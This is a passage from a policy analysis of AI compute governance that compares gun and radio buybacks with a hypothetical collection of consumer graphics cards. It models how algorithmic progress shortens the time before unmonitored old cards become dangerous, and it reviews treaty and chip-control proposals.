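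Australians handed in about 640,000 banned guns and received a little over A$300 million, or roughly A$475 for each gun. Estimates of the share collected range from 40% to 80%, which implies a total of 800,000 to 1.6 million banned guns. So even one of the best-known buy-backs in the world may have left 160,000 to 960,000 of them with their owners.

New Zealand acted even faster, banning most semi-automatic guns on 11 April 2019, less than four weeks after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. The buy-back ended that December. By February 2020 owners had handed in 61,332 guns or had gunsmiths modify them to comply with the law. But police estimates of the number of newly banned guns ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the collection could have covered anywhere from a quarter of them to nearly all. Gun owners had an interest in the higher estimate, and the Council of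 Licenced Firearms Owners' *A-G Report Says No Evidence To Back Up Safety Claims* used it to call the scheme "an abject failure".

Economists hired by the police concluded that even with better research, confidence in any estimate of the number of banned guns would stay low, partly because import records did not separate them from legal ones. Two years later the police reported, in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty*, that they still had no baseline for judging compliance and had stopped trying to calculate one. Instead, they were setting up a register of all legally held guns, which they expected to complete in 2028.

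Before the ban, the police did keep a register of one class of gun, military-style semi-automatics, which people needed a special licence endorsement to own. The register listed up to 15,037 of these guns. By February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009, and officials were processing another 4,211, mostly from dealers and people applying to keep their guns legally. Together these made up 95% of the recorded total. The police were still looking into the remaining 817, some of which were probably errors in the records.

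Registration probably explains much of this success, since the police knew whom to call and owners knew that the police had their names. Britain's 1997 handgun ban is another example. Police certificates already listed legally owned handguns, and the government bought back 162,000 of them for about £90 million, according to Reuter and Mouzos. Neither case provides much evidence about illegally owned guns.

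### Canada's buy-back

Canada's gun buyback has the most recent results and the lowest turnout. In May 2020 the federal government banned more than 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms, and later bans raised the total above 2,500. The programme to compensate individual owners did not open until January 2026. It set aside C$248.6 million, enough for about 136,000 guns, and offered from C$150 to more than C$10,000 per gun, according to CP24 (2026).

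By 9 June, individuals had declared 68,793 guns, or 41% of the 166,555 that the government estimated they owned, according to parliamentary records cited in Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock*. Juno News opposes the programme, but its count of declared guns agrees with the total of over 68,000 in the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026).

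Declaring a gun and handing it over are separate steps. In November 2026, the gun-control group PolySeSouvient wrote in its *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026) that the number of guns the government had recovered was still unknown. A government data entry from late September lists C$58.4 million in payments to individuals, according to Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*. At the government's budgeted average of about C$1,830 per gun, this would have paid for around 32,000 guns, or 19% of the estimated stock. The estimate is rough because the entry does not give the period it covers.

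The size of the stock is disputed in Canada too. In 2021 the government gave the Parliamentary Budget Officer an estimate of about 150,000 affected guns, while the industry gave one of 518,000. The estimates differed mainly because the two sides disagreed about how many unregistered guns existed. If the industry was right, individuals and businesses together had declared or claimed at most 28% of the affected guns by June 2026, and probably less, since the later bans added more models.

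The figures for businesses suggest that the government's estimate was too low. The government estimated that there were about 180,000 guns in total, which leaves only about 13,000 for businesses after subtracting those owned by individuals. But businesses claimed compensation for 74,073, more than five times as many. If officials could be this wrong about licensed dealers, who keep inventories, their estimate for private homes may also be unreliable.

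The government extended the amnesty four times, which gave owners a reason to wait. It now lasts until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the 2020 ban, probably in 2027. An owner who expected the Court to strike down the ban had little to gain from giving up a gun in 2026. *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* (Wilson, 2026), published by a gun owners' association, urged people who had already declared guns to withdraw from the program.

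### How many cards would be left

Suppose one or more governments want to collect 100 million graphics cards. If 80% of owners comply, 20 million cards remain. At 99% compliance, one million remain, and at 99.99%, 10,000 remain. The table shows how many would be left if card owners complied at the same rates as people in the earlier programmes.

| Programme | Estimated stock | Handed in | Share | Cards left out of 100 million |
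|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch radios, 1943 | 1.2 million | 800,000–840,000 | 67–70% | 30–33 million |
| Australian guns, 1996–97 | 0.8–1.6 million | About 640,000 | 40–80% | 20–60 million |
| New Zealand guns, 2019 | 55,000–240,000 | 61,332, including modified guns | 26% to nearly all | Up to 74 million |
| New Zealand guns with individual records, 2019 | 15,037 | 14,220, including cases in progress | 95% | 5 million |
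| Canadian guns owned by individuals, 2026 | 166,555 | 68,793 declared, fewer collected | 41% at most | At least 59 million |

Matching the best result in the table would still leave five million cards uncollected, and a ban on all gaming cards would leave 15 to 30 million. If each card has a one-in-a-million chance of being misused each year, as assumed earlier, a collection would have to reach 99.99% of 100 million cards to cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe to 1%.

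Several rounds of collection could help in principle. If each round collected 80% of the remaining cards, six rounds would reduce 100 million to 6,400. But the owners most willing to comply would hand over their cards first, so later rounds would probably collect a smaller share.

Random searches would not work either. Suppose the last million cards are in a million different homes, out of a billion in the participating countries. Police would have to search a thousand homes on average to find each card, and 990 million homes to raise compliance from 99% to 99.99%, even if they never overlooked a card. Tips from neighbours and sales records would reduce the number, but an owner who bought a used card for cash and told nobody would leave little evidence.

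The owners who intend harm would also be the least likely to hand in their cards. Suppose 100 of the 100 million owners intend serious harm. If 99% of ordinary owners hand in their cards but only 10% of these 100 do, the collection removes 99% of the cards but leaves 90 of the 100 dangerous owners with theirs. Canadian gun owners raised a similar objection to their programme. According to Western Standard's *Less than half of banned ‘assault style’ firearms declared*, an internal government study in 2023 found that they often considered it wasteful because it did not target smuggling and illegal sales.

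This calculation leaves out people who form a harmful plan later. Someone who gave up a card in 2027 and formed such a plan in 2030 would have to find another card, so collecting cards would do more to stop impulsive or poorly connected people than careful planners.

### What it would cost

Money is probably not the main obstacle to buying back graphics cards. Used mid-range gaming cards sell for very roughly $200 to $400, and the best new ones for well over $2,000. At an average of $300 per card, compensation for 100 million cards would cost $30 billion, which is less than half a percent of annual US federal spending. Compensation for 300 to 600 million cards would cost $90 billion to $180 billion.

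Administration would add to this cost. New Zealand's police expected to pay about NZ$120 million in compensation and up to NZ$35 million to run their gun buyback, nearly double the NZ$18 million they had planned for running it. Canada's programme has a total budget of C$742.5 million, of which about C$494 million is for everything other than compensation, according to Gunn Reid's *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected*. A programme that paid $30 billion in compensation for cards would cost about $39 billion in total at New Zealand's ratio of administration to compensation, and about $90 billion at Canada's. Administration would presumably cost less if owners posted their cards instead of bringing them to police events for inspection.

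Covering ordinary PCs would cost far more. More than a billion of them are in use, and at $400 each the compensation alone would exceed $400 billion. Owners would also need replacements immediately, so collecting PCs before governed ones were on sale would leave offices, schools and hospitals without computers.

High payments would bring in more cards but also cause problems. If the government paid above the market price, dealers would import or assemble more cards to sell to it, unless it had already stopped sales and excluded recent purchases. A reward of $10,000 for each of the last million cards would cost only $10 billion, but if owners expected it, many would refuse the first offer and wait. Someone keeping a card to do harm would not sell it at any price.

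### How cards differ from radios and guns

Graphics cards would be harder to replace after confiscation than radios or guns. Dutch engineers secretly built receivers to replace radios that had been seized, and people can make guns in a workshop, but only a few factories in the world can produce a processor fast enough to run a large model. If governments also controlled new production, every card they destroyed would permanently reduce the stock, and broken cards would be hard to replace too.

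Cards are also useful mainly when they are running, but one or two would not use enough power for a power company to notice. The best gaming card draws about 575 watts at full load, less than a hair dryer. A single card's heat and fan noise would probably be no more than a neighbour would expect from someone playing a game. A person running a model offline does not need the precautions of Dutch listeners, who had to draw the curtains and turn the volume down.

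A hidden card is harder to find when it is switched off. It fits in a shoebox and needs no maintenance for years, and its owner can keep the model on a memory stick and combine the two only when needed. But the owner can't use the card for games or work while it stays hidden. Most people would probably find $300 more useful, so compliance could be higher than in the gun programmes.

Many film editors, architects, engineers and scientists use graphics cards every day to earn their living, and few would consider them dangerous. Guns are also work tools for farmers and pest controllers, and New Zealand let some owners apply to keep banned guns for specific purposes. It had received 1,750 such applications by February 2020. A similar exemption for graphics cards could attract millions of applications, and each exempted card would remain unmonitored unless inspectors visited its owner.

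### Objections to seizure

Taking lawfully bought property from people who have done nothing wrong needs a strong justification, even with payment. Many countries' constitutions require fair compensation, and owners can spend years in court disputing the government's authority, as in Canada. The market price may also be less than an item is worth to its owner. The New Zealand auditor noted that some of the surrendered guns were family heirlooms. A freelance designer would lose the income from jobs that the replacement computer could not do.

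Collecting the computers requires a list of owners, which raises privacy concerns long before police search anyone's home. In December 2019 a faulty software update to New Zealand's gun buy-back system let a user see the records of 436 people, 34 of them in detail, including bank account and gun licence numbers. A list of homes with valuable graphics cards would also interest thieves.

*Roughly 38,000 gun owners sign up for Liberal confiscation program* (Gunn Reid, 2026) reports that Canadian officials said their gun declaration system was "not a registry" and promised to eventually destroy the data. A similar promise may encourage computer owners to declare their machines, but a government that kept that promise would lose information it needs to find undeclared computers.

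Registers can also outlast the governments that create them. Statistics Norway's *Jewish persecution during World War II* describes how official records became useful to the German occupiers, with the telegraph service's register as an apparently innocent example. The 1930 census had counted Norway's Jews, and Statistics Norway says that this figure made the genocide a little easier to plan. A register of computers would be much less sensitive than one of religion, but it would show who could run software without supervision, which a repressive government would want to know.

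Search powers can be abused more directly. A graphics card could be in almost any cupboard, so police allowed to look for one could search the whole house. Officials could use a supposed tip about a hidden card as a pretext to search the home of a journalist or political opponent. If the ban included laptops and phones, police would also get the person's messages. The exemption for Quisling's party during the radio confiscations shows how easily a government can spare its friends. Those confiscations were meant to cut people off from independent news, and taking away general-purpose computers could have the same effect even if nobody intended it, since people use them to communicate privately and publish.

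Courts could limit the abuse by requiring specific evidence before each search, as they do for other crimes. This would protect most households, but also anyone who hid a card without leaving evidence. A government that keeps ordinary limits on searches has no realistic chance of finding the last few thousand machines. This objection to confiscation is stronger than the privacy objection to monitoring software, which at least lets people keep their computers.

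Uneven enforcement would undermine the effort. Canada's gun programme does not operate in Alberta and Saskatchewan because of provincial laws, and PolySeSouvient says that about 8,600 declared guns there remain uncollected. The problem is worse between countries because no national government can override another. If countries with 5% of the world's cards refused to take part, five million of every 100 million cards would remain even with perfect compliance everywhere else. Smugglers could then sell them abroad for much more than they had paid. Participating countries would bear the economic cost while their rivals kept the hardware.

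### Could a grave enough danger change public opinion?

Supporters of seizure can reply that these objections assume people's view of the danger won't change. If a person with one gaming card could kill millions, most people might accept losing their cards and even being searched. Property and privacy rights already give way in emergencies, as when governments requisition vehicles in wartime or quarantine people during epidemics.

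The gun programmes provide some support for this. Gun Control Australia, a campaign group, says that about 88% of Australians supported the new national gun laws in late 1996. Australia acted quickly again after the terror attack at Bondi Beach in December 2025. Within days, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced what he said would be the biggest collection of weapons since Port Arthur. Bearing Arms, an American pro-gun site, reported the announcement with disapproval in *Australia's First Response to Bondi Beach?* (2025).

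An attack with AI could have a similar effect on public opinion, but broad support would not guarantee near-total compliance. If 88% of owners supported a ban on cards and handed theirs in while the rest refused, 12 million of every 100 million cards would remain. That support may also fade. Canada announced its ban less than two weeks after a mass shooting in Nova Scotia killed 22 people, but nearly six years passed before it asked individual owners to declare their banned guns, and most went undeclared.

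The largest problem is that the government in each of these countries acted only after people had died. Gun deaths are terrible but limited, and a country can learn from one attack how to prevent the next. But if the first misuse of a powerful model were a catastrophe, public acceptance would come too late. The reply works best if smaller AI disasters come first, frighten people enough to change the law, and leave enough time to collect the machines.

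## Comparing the rates: can the gap close in time?

Replacing, retrofitting and collecting old computers all take years, and in the meantime better software makes the remaining ones more capable. Universal oversight could therefore arrive too late even if governments did everything well. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects compute-based governance to become infeasible at some point if algorithms keep improving, for example once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Combining an estimate of that date with a survival curve for existing cards gives a rough count of the unmonitored cards that would still work by then.

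### When one machine is enough

Suppose shops sell 100 million gaming cards just before every new card starts to carry a working oversight mechanism. *D* is again the number of years until those governed cards go on sale, and *S*(*x*) is the share of cards that still work *x* years after their sale. At the crossing time, *t* = ln(*R*/*p*) / ln(*a*), the newest ungoverned cards are *t* − *D* years old, so:

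cards left = 100 million × *S*(*t* − *D*)

For the baseline, let *D* be four years, the slow end of the CNAS estimate for designing secure chips. Lifetimes follow AI Impacts' middle assumption, a normal distribution with a mean of six years and a spread of 1.5. The dangerous task and the card are those of the earlier example, a 90-day training run on 1,000 H100s (*R*) and a card a third as fast as one H100 (*p*), so *R*/*p* is 3,000. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (*a* = 3):

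1. The crossing comes after about 7.3 years, as before.
2. The newest ungoverned cards are then 7.3 − 4 = 3.3 years old.
3. That is 1.8 standard deviations below the average lifetime, so about 96% of them still work.

If manufacturers started design work at the end of 2026, governed cards would reach shops at the end of 2030. The crossing would come in spring 2034, with 96 million of the 100 million older cards still working. At sixfold progress, it would come less than six months after governed cards went on sale. At 16-fold progress, it would come 2.9 years after design work started, before governed cards went on sale.

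The calculation follows only the newest cards because they last longest, but older cards also add to the total. If manufacturers had been selling 100 million cards a year, about 600 million would be working at the time of the last ungoverned sale, and about 270 million of those would still work 3.3 years later. Most would be slower than the card in the example. At threefold progress, a typical gaming card, at 0.05 H100-equivalents, would reach the crossing 1.7 years after the example card. About 74% of the newest typical cards would still work by then.

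### How slow progress would have to be

Waiting would work fairly well if only about 3,000 of the 100 million cards were left at the crossing, a number that carried a 0.3% yearly risk in the earlier illustration. The crossing would then have to come no sooner than 16 years from now, four years for governed cards to appear and twelve for the old ones to fail. The fastest progress that allows this is:

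*a* = (*R*/*p*)^(1/16) = 3,000^(1/16) ≈ 1.65

Most estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of roughly two to six. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 from the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete. This figure includes later stages of training as well as pre-training, but it relies on only two model families to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute.

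In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pools four estimates of the rate of progress and gets a central figure of 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. At 2.5, about 81% of the newest ungoverned cards would still work at the crossing. If the range is a 95% interval, the chance of progress slower than 1.65 is only about 6% under Tadepalli's distribution.

Two estimates fall below the limit. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of around 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. The small-scale gain that Gundlach and colleagues found, less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, is at most about 1.5-fold a year. At 1.6-fold a year, fewer than 200 of the 100 million cards would remain at the crossing.

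However, both figures largely leave out better training data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for most software progress. Someone training a model on an old card in 2035 could use the data available then. A patient owner could also train at a much larger scale than the experiments covered.

Governments might try to slow progress to 1.65-fold by limiting researchers' access to compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically, and recommends combining them with other measures, such as legal ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has mostly favoured large training runs, but suggests that a long compute shortage might lead to algorithms that work better in small ones. If so, a treaty that closed large clusters could speed up the progress most useful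 to someone with a single card. This is conjecture, since nobody has yet observed such a shortage.

Progress could also accelerate if AI systems take over more AI research. Tadepalli models this while holding compute and the number of human researchers fixed. Progress becomes self-accelerating in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. If progress does accelerate, assuming a constant *a* would put the crossing too late.

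The 1.65 limit also depends on all the cards wearing out at a similar age. If the spread of lifetimes is three years instead of 1.5, the number of cards takes 18 years to fall to about 3,000, and progress must average no more than 1.44-fold. With a constant failure rate it takes 90 years, and the limit drops to 1.09-fold.

### Waiting, retrofitting and buying back

The table compares three options, which are waiting, a retrofit and a buy-back. The retrofit takes two years and reaches 90% of the cards, and manufacturers fit the same feature to every new card from then on. Two years is optimistic for gaming cards, because MIRI's estimate of one to two years applies only to accelerators that someone already tracks. The buy-back collects 80% of the cards in the fourth year, when governed replacements go on sale. That share is about the highest anyone claims for Australia's gun programme.

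| | *a* = 1.65 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 | *a* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task needs 1,000 H100s today** | | | | | |
| Years until the crossing | 16.0 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Cards left after waiting only | About 3,000 | 15 million | 96 million | Nearly 100 million | All, with more on sale |
| Cards left after the retrofit | None | 90,000 | 6.8 million | 9.9 million | 10 million |
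| Cards left after the buy-back | About 650 | 3 million | 19 million | 20 million | All, because the crossing comes first |
| **Task needs 100,000 H100s today** | | | | | |
| Years until the crossing | 25.2 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Cards left after waiting only | None | About 2 | 16 million | 98 million | Nearly 100 million |

The retrofit does better than the buy-back in every column because it reaches more cards and ends ungoverned sales two years earlier. At threefold progress, it still leaves 6.8 million working cards unmonitored. If a buy-back then collected 80% of those, about 1.4 million would remain. That rate is optimistic, since the owners of these cards have already avoided an update.

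Waiting works much better if the dangerous task needs 100,000 H100s today, because the limit on yearly progress then rises from 1.65 to 2.2. The higher limit is within the range of serious estimates of yearly progress, but most central estimates are above it.

### When danger needs a pool of machines

Some dangerous tasks may need many machines at once, such as a large training run or thousands of copies of a model working together. The total capability of the remaining machines then matters more than whether any of them still work. If *N* machines were working at the time of the last ungoverned sale, their effective capacity *t* years later is:

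effective capacity = *N* × *S*(*t*) × *a*ᵗ

Each year, failures and disposal remove some share *r* of the machines, while better algorithms multiply what the rest can do by *a*. Capacity therefore changes by a factor of *a*(1 − *r*), which is below one only if:

*r* > 1 − 1/*a*

Owners would have to retire half of the remaining machines every year at twofold progress, 67% at threefold and 83% at sixfold.

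Actual retirement seems to be much slower. Epoch AI estimates that the combined speed of Nvidia's Volta chips fell by about 26% during 2023 and stayed level during 2024, while that of Ampere chips fell by about 7% during 2024. At threefold progress, even the 26% loss would have left the Volta chips with 2.2 times their earlier effective capacity. These estimates probably miss some scrapping, but effective capacity would fall only if the true annual loss exceeded two-thirds, which is more than two and a half times the largest loss recorded.

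If card lifetimes follow the normal distribution, retirement eventually outpaces progress, but only after a long time. Six years after the last sale, half the cards have failed, but at threefold annual progress each survivor can do 729 times as much, so the pool is 365 times as capable as at the start. Capacity peaks at about 600 times its starting level after 7.7 years, and doesn't fall back to that starting level until more than 13 years after the last sale. Progress may well slow before then, but at present rates, waiting for the cards to fail would fall far short of closing the gap in time.

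Home cards would lose much of this capacity to slow internet connections. This loss would delay a dangerous training run less than it may seem, because progress at threefold a year would make up for a tenfold loss of efficiency in 2.1 years.

Removing machines from the pool also buys time. If governments remove a share *f* of its capacity, algorithms need this many years to make up the loss:

time gained = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*a*)

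A retrofit that covers 90% of the machines delays the crossing by 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year and by 1.3 years if it is sixfold. A buy-back of 80% delays it by 1.5 and 0.9 years respectively. If one machine is enough, removing the others does not delay the crossing, but it lowers the chance that someone who wants to misuse a card has one.

People who can link a few machines reach the danger point before anyone with a single card. The baseline task needs 3,000 cards today, but if progress is threefold a year, it will need only 37 by the time governed cards go on sale. Those 37 cards equal about 12 H100s, which is below MIRI's registration limit of 16.

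### Which inputs matter most

The rate of algorithmic progress has the largest effect. Raising it from twofold to threefold makes the baseline crossing 4.3 years earlier and increases the share of the newest cards still working at the crossing from 15% to 96%. The design time matters less. If governed cards went on sale today and progress were threefold, a fifth of the last ungoverned cards would still work at the crossing.

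The compute that a dangerous task needs, *R*, is the least well known input. A hundredfold error in *R* moves the crossing by about as much as the difference between twofold and threefold progress. The open questions in a MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), include what counts as a dangerous AI activity and how many chips governments could not quickly locate. Barnett writes that there is no clear point of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it.

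Waiting leaves about 3,000 cards at the crossing if *R*/*p* equals *a*¹⁶. At twofold progress, this means the dangerous task would need about 22,000 H100s for 90 days today, roughly a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training runs. That is quite possible, but nobody knows the true value of *R*, so it is uncertain whether waiting works at that rate.

At threefold progress, the task would have to need 14 million H100s, or about 66 times the compute of the largest known runs. At sixfold, it would have to need about 940 billion H100s, or about 30,000 times all the accelerators sold by mid-2026. At the sixfold rate, a policy of waiting would therefore fail even if *R* were better known, unless algorithmic progress slowed or reached a limit.

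### If there is a limit to algorithmic progress

A lower limit on the compute needed for training could prevent the crossing. If no method could train a human-level system with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, Carlsmith's middle figure, training one would take about 1,300 of the example's cards running for 90 days, or 320 running for a year.

Those groups are equivalent to about 430 and 110 H100s, well above MIRI's registration limit. Governments could then ignore individual cards and look for large clusters, or for networks of small ones working together. This approach would not work at the low end of Carlsmith's range, and might not work for models with narrower dangerous abilities.

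### If the dangerous model is available to download

A floor on training compute offers little protection if someone can download the finished model. According to *Small models, big threats*, the graphics chips in ordinary MacBooks are already fast enough to run many advanced and potentially dangerous models.

The crossing then depends on when a developer first releases, or fails to keep secret, a dangerous model small enough for one card. Suppose, for illustration, that the first dangerous model appears in mid-2029. If one-card models still lag by 6 to 12 months, a card people already own could run an equally capable model by mid-2030, before governed cards go on sale in the baseline.

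The number of cards remaining at that point would fall to about 3,000 only if nobody released or leaked such a model before the end of 2042. Slower progress in training would help only by delaying the model's creation. Withholding dangerous models could keep the crossing from happening through a download, but someone with enough unmonitored hardware could still train one.

### If only the most capable models are dangerous

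The model also assumes that a capability dangerous today will still be dangerous when a single card can produce it. Sastry and colleagues argue that the effect of algorithmic progress on compute governance depends largely on whether relative or absolute capability matters. If relative capability matters, an old card that matches today's frontier seven years from now may do little harm.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the leaders' advantage will last. It compares a developer with a fixed training budget of $1,000 to developers whose spending grows exponentially. The small developer still benefits from better algorithms and hardware, while the large ones get diminishing returns from extra compute, so their models eventually become close in quality. But the paper measures quality by how well the models predict text, and a small difference there could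 still matter a great deal in a contest between attackers and defenders.

### What another year of ungoverned sales costs

Delaying the end of sales does the most damage when waiting might otherwise have worked. At twofold progress, 4.5 million of the last 100 million ungoverned cards would still work at the crossing if sales ended in three years, compared with 15 million if they ended in four years and 36 million if they ended in five. At threefold progress, most of the cards would survive until the crossing even without a delay, so the same delays raise the number only from 87 million to 96 million and then 99 million.

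The newest machines are faster than older ones and have the most years of use left. Estimates of the yearly improvement in computing speed per dollar range from 1.3-fold, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, to about 1.5-fold, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). If cards at the same price improve at the lower rate, those sold in four years will be almost as fast as an H100. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, those future cards would reach the crossing about a year before today's best cards do.

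*From AGI to ASI* estimates that hardware and algorithmic improvements together cut computing costs at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Ending ungoverned sales would stop unmonitored machines from getting the hardware improvements.

Accelerator sales are growing, and the chips are getting faster. Shipments of the Google AI chips that Broadcom supplies rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, according to Epoch AI. The combined computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip shipped was about 20% faster than in the previous quarter.

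Some of the damage from delay would be hard to undo. A government can still look for chips it failed to register, but it can't remove knowledge of a published method. Barnett rates the spread of untracked hardware as difficult to reverse and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Extra computing power can also weaken an agreement that both sides are keeping. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips continue to double every six months. The trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two, so inspectors have less and less time to discover a violation.

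In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for the countries to keep cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. Both figures depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. The response time shrinks because computing power grows, and it would stop shrinking if neither country added chips during the pause.

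## Policies proposed in response

Nobody has a way to bring old computers under monitoring quickly, so most proposals take other approaches. Some would slow the research that makes old computers more capable, or stop manufacturers from adding to the stock of unmonitored ones. Others would leave small computers alone and prepare before they become dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has examined the most extreme option, watching people instead of machines.

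### Slowing the algorithms

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed in *Time* magazine that governments set a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it as training methods improve. A draft treaty from the same year would have banned systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulated those above 10²¹. Member states would have met at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, since better algorithms would let people build dangerous systems with less compute.

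If governments keep lowering a ceiling on training compute, it will eventually apply to home computers. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and training becomes three times as efficient each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the ceiling to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP after a little over five years. The gaming card in the earlier examples, with a third of an H100's speed, can perform that much calculation in a year. If efficiency instead grew sixfold each year, the ceiling would fall to that level in just over three years. Enforcing it would then require checking what people do with single graphics cards. The card can already reach the lower threshold in the 2023 draft, 10²¹ FLOP, in about four months.

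MIRI's draft treaty tries to keep unmonitored computers from becoming dangerous by restricting AI research itself. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they think these are necessary for three reasons. First, compute requirements are steadily falling, which would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump could undermine the treaty with little warning. Third, an approach other than deep learning might succeed with so little compute that limits on chips would not affect it.

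The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered computers, and better AI chips. The drafters suggest the restrictions might also have to cover research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, but work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

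The main objection is that research is harder to police than chips. Some of the best evidence for this is in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). It cites Barnett's finding that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". They are half the size at which MIRI's draft would require owners to register them, and a patient researcher could do 10²¹ FLOP of experiments on one good gaming card.

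However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable innovations help mainly at large scale. Researchers who want to advance the state of the art therefore need more compute, which makes them easier to find.

Scher proposes watching researchers as well as their hardware. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. He lists 28 verification methods and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could pay for tips, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

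He also expects most people to obey the law. He informally guesses that a ban would cut total frontier research effort to between 1 and 10% of its previous level. If yearly progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to effort, cutting effort to a share *e* of its old level turns a yearly factor of *a* into *a*ᵉ. With a tenth of the effort, threefold yearly progress becomes 3^0.1, or 1.12-fold. The baseline crossing in the previous section would then come after 73 years instead of 7.3.

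That is probably too hopeful, because the researchers who carry on would pick the most promising ideas first. If progress instead depends on the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort slows threefold progress to 1.42-fold, and the crossing comes after 23 years. Waiting for old cards to fail would work fairly well at both rates, since they are below the 1.65-fold limit. Sixfold progress would slow only to 1.76-fold, which is slightly too fast. So a leaky ban could still help a great deal if Scher's guess about effort is roughly right.

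The guess could turn out to be wrong if AI systems do research. Secret research now needs both experts and computers, but Scher points out that once AI systems are good enough at research, it will need only computers. Copies of a model do not talk to whistleblowers and are not deterred by the threat of prison. He considers data centres unknown to the authorities the most difficult problem for verification, because people could use them both to run AI researchers and to test the ideas those researchers produce.

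One relatively promising proposal is to have inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar techniques. This would make it hard for someone to use a secret discovery on a large cluster, but it would not stop them from using it on their own graphics cards.

The historical precedents for controlling knowledge are mixed. Scher and colleagues cite American law on nuclear secrets, which classifies information about weapon design from the moment someone creates it, and the US rules that treated encryption as a military export until 1996. The encryption rules did not stop Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP from spreading abroad after its release in 1991, and his supporters legally exported its source code as a printed book. Improvements to AI algorithms may be similarly hard to contain, because they are often short enough to describe in a few pages.

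A ban on teaching and publishing would also seriously restrict free speech. Scher warns that governments could misuse such rules to suppress legitimate research or repress opponents, and he is unsure how easily countries could verify compliance.

### Limiting new chips

MIRI's draft treaty would also have inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could cap yearly production at enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. The cap would stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement to race ahead in AI.

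If governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, they would fall back on banning all new AI chips. Society would lose the useful work those chips could have done, and inspectors would still have to check that factories were not making them. The effect on home computers would depend on the definition of an AI chip, which the draft leaves to a later annex. If the definition excluded gaming cards, factories could keep making them for home computers, which are the hardest machines for universal oversight to reach.

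*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments set hard legal caps on the compute used to train AI models and on the compute used to run them, to prevent the models from becoming too powerful or too fast. Security features in specialised AI chips would help enforce the caps. Aguirre considers this practical because so few companies make the chips.

Most proposals deal only with training, so a cap on running models is unusual. In principle, it better addresses the danger from existing computers, because their owners are far more likely to run a downloaded model than to train one. But a gaming card bought last year lacks the security features Aguirre wants, and a cap aimed at superhuman systems would presumably be far above what one card can do.

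In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, suggested that if stronger action than legal liability became necessary, governments could cut the world's available industrial computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years to give people time to prepare. In the more advanced version, each industrial AI chip would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines while keeping their own running. Buterin deliberately exempts consumer hardware.

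None of these plans covers machines already sold. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has Buterin's switch, older chips will still make up a tenth of the total after two and a half years. The switch could not deliver a 90% cut before then. A 99% cut would take five years, unless governments also shut down older data centres by other means. They could do that for the large ones, which are easy to find.

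The exemption for consumer hardware matters more as the cut gets deeper. A 99% cut to the 31 million H100-equivalents of accelerators sold by mid-2026 would leave about 310,000. The world's gaming cards, estimated roughly at 15 to 30 million H100-equivalents, would make up about 98% of the remaining capacity. Slow home connections would stop these cards from replacing the missing data centres, but developers would have a strong reason to try using them.

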